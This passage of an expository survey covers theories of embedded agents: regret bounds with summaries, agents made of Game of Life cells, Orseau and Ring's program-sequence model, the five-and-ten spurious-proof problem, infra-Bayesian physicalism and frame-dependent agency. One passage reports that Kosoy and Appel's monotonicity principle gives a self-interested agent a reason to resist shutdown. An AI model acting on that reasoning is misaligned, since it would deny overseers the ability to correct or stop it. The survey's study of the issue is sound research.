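- The *averaging time* $\tau$ measures how long it takes to evaluate the best policy that uses only the summaries. After any history, its average reward over the next $T$ steps must be within $\tau/T$ of its long-run average.
- The *distortion* $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the optimal values of the same action after two histories with the same summary, for any planning horizon of at least $\tau$. Abel and colleagues' distortion instead compares the agent's own performance at different times.

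With $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, regret relative to the best possible long-run average is at most

$$\Big(120\sqrt{SA\ln(2T^2)} + 5\tau\Big)T^{4/5} + 4\Delta T + (54SA + 18\ln T)\,T^{1/5} + 2\tau^5.$$

The bound depends on the number of summaries instead of the number of environment states. The agent doesn't need realizability, since it has no hypotheses about the environment. But the term $4\Delta T$ grows linearly with $T$, so the agent may lose up to $4\Delta$ per step forever. Dong and colleagues give cases where even the best policy based on the summaries loses at least $\Delta$ per step.

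In the two-room example, a robot with a single summary has a distortion of almost 2. The robot earns nearly two rewards less by staying put for one step in the cold room than by staying in the warm room, because it then needs another step to move out. The bound therefore allows a loss of about 8 per step, although the robot actually loses 0.5 and could never lose more than 1.

The bound is loose even if the summaries are perfect. With ten summaries, four actions and an averaging time of 10, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about $2 \times 10^{19}$ steps, or more than 600 million years at 1,000 steps per second. Dong and colleagues accept that such bounds are very weak and value them mainly for qualitative insight. One insight is that as the agent gathers more experience, it can compete with policies that take longer to evaluate, although doubling the averaging time may require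 32 times as many steps.

They also simulate a service station. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs the station 50 cents per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service costs nothing and has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on each step. New customers arrive much less often if any of the last twelve waited longer than one step. Always working fast earns 50 cents per step, and always working slowly earns about 9 cents.

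The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, but over 200 simulated runs the agent learned that its choices affect future arrivals, and its earnings improved. A policy-gradient learner that tried slightly more fast service never moved away from slow service. If it worked fast 10 per cent of the time, the chance of twelve customers in a row getting fast service was only about 0.08 per cent, so its reputation hardly changed.

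The successful agent used schedules that Dong and colleagues had tuned for the simulation. The version in the theorem, which discards its past experience whenever its planning horizon grows, took far longer to improve.

Traps make this bound useless. In the two-door problem, the robot's average reward depends forever on its first choice, so every policy has an infinite averaging time. The service station problem has no such trap, because the agent can always rebuild its reputation.

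### An agent made of cells

The *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton discussed in 2024, is that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may lack the capacity to learn the optimal policy, so it should keep adapting an approximate one. Researchers usually study this by limiting an agent's memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues instead place the agent inside its environment, which limits its capacity automatically.

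The *universal-local environment* of Lewandowski and colleagues consists of infinitely many cells that all follow the same local rule and can together run any algorithm. Conway's Game of Life is an example. Each square on an infinite grid is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. They use the game to show that such environments exist, and don't propose to program an agent in it.

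An agent is then a finite group of cells. Some hold its internal state, and others serve as inputs or outputs. The environment's rule produces everything the agent does, including its learning. If a 10-by-10 block in the Game of Life holds the internal state, the 44 cells bordering the block can affect it within one step, and the 96 cells up to two cells away can affect it within two.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the cells that can affect the internal state over some number of steps are exactly the agent's inputs, then the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP. Under this condition, the usual division between agent and environment correctly describes a process entirely inside the grid.

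The agent's capacity is limited, however large the agent is. A block of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible configurations, about $10^{30}$. If its inputs stay the same, it must start to repeat itself within that many steps. A bigger block could take longer to repeat, but the grid would still be infinitely bigger.

### Predictable complexity

Finite capacity alone doesn't force an agent to keep learning, since a robot with two internal states can solve the two-room problem once and for all. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the agent a different objective, *interactivity*. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $y$, then

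$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}).$$

"Behaviour" means the sequence of inputs and outputs over a fixed number of steps. A robot that always turns left has almost no interactivity, because its behaviour is too simple. One that tosses a coin at every step also has almost none, because its past doesn't help predict its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

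They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve is at most its capacity and at least a fixed fraction of it, up to constants. They also argue that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, though they call this claim speculative.

An agent can have high interactivity without adapting. Suppose a robot stores the results of 1,000 coin tosses and uses them to choose its turns, returning to the start whenever it reaches the end of the list. After the first pass, its next 1,000 turns are complex and perfectly predictable, so its interactivity is close to 1,000 bits. Yet the robot never adapts. The proof that an agent must keep learning doesn't rule this robot out because, under its definition, any change in internal state is learning, even a change of position in the list.

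No program can compute interactivity in general, so the practical version uses prediction errors. A predictor estimates the discounted sum of the agent's future behaviour. The agent's score is the total squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus that of a copy that keeps learning. If the totals are 5 and 2, the score is 3. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. The theorem that stopping learning is suboptimal therefore depends heavily on the choice of objective, and does not show that an agent seeking ordinary rewards must keep learning.

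The experiment leaves out the external world. The agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and its policy turns the last action into the next one. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy generates a short sequence of imagined actions, ten in the main setting.
2. One copy of the predictor stays frozen during the sequence while another learns from it.
3. The policy changes slightly to increase the difference between their errors.
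4. The agent takes a real action, and the real predictor learns from it.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. *ReLU* networks, a standard design, have units that output zero for negative inputs. *Deep linear* networks have several layers but compute only linear functions, apart from a final step that keeps the actions within a fixed range. The linear policy kept its interactivity high by producing slowly changing waves, which a fixed predictor could predict only briefly. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better.

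The result may be weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear policy. The networks had at most four layers, but training works through all ten imagined steps, so it behaves like training a network with up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say that the resulting instability could partly explain the difference.

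### Damage and self-reference

This research mainly addresses one of Demski and Garrabrant's four problem areas, world-models that have to fit inside a small agent. It offers much less on damage to the agent or on environments that predict the agent.

A bounded agent's update function never changes. A modeller could include Miles's whisky by making one observation set the exploration rate to 0.9. The results about limiting size and distortion would still hold, because they allow any update function, but getting drunk would count as an ordinary step of learning. Dong and colleagues' theorem covers only one algorithm, so it would not apply if the environment interfered with that algorithm's table or exploration.

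The cell model represents damage more naturally because it needs no special rule for broken parts. A rock that hits the agent is a pattern that crosses the surrounding cells and can ruin part of the agent. But the model is equivalent to a POMDP only if all those surrounding cells count as inputs. The rock is then an observation, and the damaged agent is the same agent in another internal state. None of the theorems covers how to avoid or survive such an observation.

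In both Abel and Dong, the environment responds only to the agent's history and latest action, so it can include customers who learn the agent's habits but not a predictor that reads its policy, as in Newcomb's problem. In the cell model, neighbouring cells could react directly to the agent's internal cells, though Lewandowski and colleagues do not analyse this. Their experimental agent learns to predict its own actions, as Self-AIXI does, but it cannot observe the parameters or the learning rule that produce them.

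In the cell model, the modeller must also decide which cells belong to the agent, because every cell follows the same rule and that rule doesn't mark where the agent ends.

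## Models without a fixed line between agent and environment

In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, the agent is a block of cells that the modeller marks off from the rest of the grid. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a model that requires a boundary between agent and world only at the start.

The model has two stages. In the first, *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory lie inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. An outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. The second stage, *space-time embedding*, removes that device. The environment runs the agent's program as one of its own processes, so it also limits the program's time and memory.

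This leaves no separate actions or observations, only a sequence of programs $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, where $\pi_t$ stands for the agent's entire code and memory at step $t$. The value of a sequence so far is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

$\Pi$ is the set of all programs, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the universe produces $\pi_t$ next. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The optimal agent is

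$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1),$$

where $\Pi^{l}$ contains the programs of at most $l$ bits. Without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. Later programs can be any length that the universe allows.

The maximisation happens only once, over the first program. The value equation contains only sums, like the equation for evaluating a fixed policy in an MDP. The Bellman optimality equation has no counterpart here, because there is no choice between actions at any later step. Similarly, the designer of an MDPEA can pick the best brain, but nobody chooses anything afterwards. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the first program exercises "genuine choice", and that the programmers are part of the universe too.

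### Two programs in a shed

Suppose a programmer wants to log the weather on an old computer in a shed. Power surges sometimes overwrite the program with junk, and nobody comes to repair it. The programmer is choosing between two programs, Fast and Careful. Fast takes a reading at every step, while Careful takes fewer readings because it spends part of its time repairing itself from backups.

Let $\gamma_t = 0.1 \times 0.9^{t-1}$. If a program survives each step with probability $s$ and provides utility $c$ per step while it is intact, the value equation gives

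$$V = \sum_{t \ge 2} 0.1 \times 0.9^{t-1} s^{t-1} c = 0.1\,c\,\frac{0.9\,s}{1-0.9\,s}.$$

| Program | Length | Utility per step | Chance of loss per step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 400 bits | 1 | 20% | 0.26 |
| Careful | 900 bits | 0.6 | 2% | 0.45 |

Careful is optimal if the programmer can write 900 bits. With a limit of 500 bits, Fast is optimal because it is the only candidate left.

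If the surges stopped, Fast would become the better program, but Careful would turn into Fast only if its own code, running on that computer, produced the change. A program that monitors the voltage and switches at the right time is a third candidate, with its own length and probabilities. Likewise, some candidates learn and others don't, and no theorem establishes that the best one learns or how quickly it does so.

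An environment that contains the agent's code can respond to that code directly. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the limit. Thompson sampling has an optimality theorem for very general environments, but those environments respond only to the agent's actions, not to its code.

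### Too few assumptions?

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, says the model can express any kind of embedding, but objects that it gives no way to obtain $\rho$. An ordinary learner estimates its environment from observations, but this model makes no assumptions about observations. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. For a less embedded agent in the same paper, they suggest a universal prior like AIXI's, adjusted for whatever the designers know. Designers could try that here too, but they would have to learn about the universe before the model's first step.

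Hibbard's alternative, the *self-modelling agent*, brings back actions and observations. It records how much value followed each of its past actions, learns to predict that value, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It can learn that extra memory tends to increase value without simulating a smarter version of itself. Hibbard compares this to estimating how well a chess program would play with a deeper search before anyone builds it. But the agent needs a source of random numbers that no other agent can read, so part of it must be inaccessible to the environment.

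Orseau and Ring's model seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their doubt is reasonable. For any program short enough to qualify, one can invent a universe and a utility function that make it optimal, so the definition alone doesn't rule out any such program.

The model's generality is still useful for describing what partial embeddings leave out. In an MDPEA, the modeller has to define every kind of damage in advance. In Orseau and Ring's model, half a brain is a string of bits like any other, so damage needs no separate definition. A program can also improve or wreck the machine that runs it. However, the model loses the compatibility with existing algorithms that Miles stopped short of full embedding to keep.

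One of their examples uses the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The optimal agent is the starting square whose heart is expected to survive longest, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders. Nothing in the square needs to represent this goal. The heart may also drift away from the original cells, and after a few steps there may be no clear border between the agent and the rest of the grid.

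Demski and Garrabrant instead object that the model defines intelligence through a superintelligent designer, who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent has to make its decisions from inside reality.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note. A dualistic agent has a function that assigns 5 to one action and 10 to the other, so it takes the \$10 note. An embedded agent has no such function, and if it knows its own program well enough to deduce which note it will take, it has to work out what would happen if it took the note it provably won't take. Conditional probability again gives $0/0$, and logic can give a wrong answer.

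Demski and Garrabrant show this with two short programs, an agent and a universe, that can refer to each other's code. The universe pays out whichever note the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

The agent takes the 5 instead of the expected 10 if its search is long enough. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

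1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. The agent eventually finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the 5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this fact itself, because it knows both programs.
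5. *Löb's theorem* says that if one can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", then one can prove $P$. So $P$ really does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and giving the agent more time to think would not prevent it. The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and the proof is valid only because the agent rejects the 10.

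Some obvious repairs don't help much either. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and takes whichever note those proofs show to be better, gets this problem right. But if the universe's program is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be a spurious one. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces these two programs can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. If the agent is uncertain about its own hardware, the conditional probabilities are well defined, but not necessarily sensible. For example, a robot that always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, will expect right turns to go badly and so keep turning left.

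Random exploration works better. A Q-learner that faced the same two notes many times would try both and learn they are worth 5 and 10, without having to deduce anything about its own program. For a reasoner that can study its own program, exploration helps only if the reasoner can't predict when it will explore. Even then, it learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an interviewer who can read source code is hiring a security guard. The interviewer might still hire an agent that steals once at random, but would not hire one that steals whenever it can. The car company's trial of careful driving was misleading for the same reason.

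A programmer outside the five-and-ten problem can easily solve it by writing a different agent. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this already divides the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, and they consider making that division most of the work. Orseau and Ring's single maximisation relies on the same division. It would assign a value of \$5 to the proof-searching program and \$10 to a program that just takes the larger note, so it would select the second. This determines what the designer should install, but not how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

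### Which programs does the universe run?

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to give the agent a way to reason from inside its environment. They start from a problem with dualistic hypotheses, which treat the agent as separate from its environment. The laws of physics don't describe the agent's camera, so a dualistic hypothesis also needs *bridge rules*, which specify where the agent is and how physical states turn into its observations. These rules make hypotheses longer and slower to learn. They can also mislead the agent into taking seriously a hypothesis such as "once every pixel turns black, anything might happen", because it is a simple hypothesis about a camera. A towel over the camera would turn every pixel black without changing the laws of physics.

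Their agent doesn't need bridge rules. It knows its own source code and works out where in the universe that code is running. Each of its hypotheses consists of a set of physical states and a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The belief is a set of probability distributions, as in the rest of infra-Bayesianism. An operation called the *bridge transform* then derives which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had that program's output been different.

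The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.9 if it is 1. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be these two distributions over the states of the lamp. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is *not* running is at most

$$1 - d_{\text{TV}}(\phi_0, \phi_1),$$

where the *total variation distance* $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The distance here is 0.7, so the program is running with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp ignored the program, the distance would be 0 and the program might not be running at all.

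The agent can never be sure that a program is not running, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal more computation. It also has to start without probabilities for the outputs of programs. If it already knew a program's output, such as the result of $2+2$, the universe would automatically count as running that program. With ordinary probability distributions, almost every program would seem to be running all the time.

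To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy, and calculates the worst expected loss among them. It counts its program's response to a history only if the universe really ran the program through that history, so an agent with implanted memories doesn't affect the result. Kosoy and Appel call this rule tentative.

The procedure restores a function from policies to losses for the agent to optimise. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that leaves its own output open in this way would compare getting \$5 with getting \$10 and take the \$10. The modeller still has to specify the agent's source code and its sets of actions and observations, but not where they are in the physical universe.

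In this framework, running more programs can never make things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. The agent plans for the worst case and can't rule out that extra programs are running somewhere, so it has already counted any harm they would do. The destruction of the whole universe is therefore always the worst outcome. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing is worse than death, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. The principle fits human preferences badly, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than no universe at all. Kosoy and Appel find this puzzling and discuss several explanations, including a flaw in the formalism.

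Kosoy and Appel prove no learning results. Their theorems concern the bridge transform, for finite sets and a fixed number of steps. They show that if the world has an ordinary boundary between agent and environment, and nothing in it simulates the agent, each policy has the same loss as in the dualistic theory. This is a useful check, but it gives no regret bound for worlds without a boundary. The bounds for imprecise bandits and robust MDPs belong to the dualistic version of infra-Bayesianism. They expect low regret to be possible if an experiment can reveal the true hypothesis at little loss, an assumption that rules out the two-door problem. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems, having worked mostly on bandits.

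### Choosing where the agent ends

Another response is to accept that the boundary is a choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that nobody can check any of these conditions without first choosing a *frame*, a set of commitments about what each condition means.

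Their examples include a thermostat, around which one could draw several boundaries. The boundary around a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. If a learner processes its observations with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers. What counts as having a goal is just as flexible, because even a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. A fixed rule that maps observations to actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

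Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies. In the whisky problem, for example, the short road looks better if the agent's actions are defined as the moves its body makes, and the long road is better if they are defined as the moves it intends. The whisky and the agent's hardware are the same in both cases.

The argument is philosophical, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. They give no formal definition of a frame and no proof that agency depends on one. But if they are right, the boundary a theorem assumes need not exist in nature. A researcher can choose one, check whether the theorem's conditions hold for it, and use the result for as long as they do. For example, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that a suitable block of cells is equivalent to an agent in a POMDP.

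Choosing a boundary doesn't make the conditions hold. If a predictor reads the agent's policy, the environment depends on that policy whether the boundary is drawn around the agent's body or its sensors. In the Game of Life, a boundary that encloses the agent at step 1 may cut through it by step 100.

It also doesn't tell an embedded agent which boundary to use when it makes decisions. Demski and Garrabrant consider two robots with the same code and the same experiences. If a robot draws the boundary around itself alone, it controls one action, but if it draws the boundary around everything that runs its code, it controls both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, the robots defect if they use the narrow boundary, and both earn more if they use the wide one, because they cooperate. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a boundary, and that choice determines what these robots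 should do.
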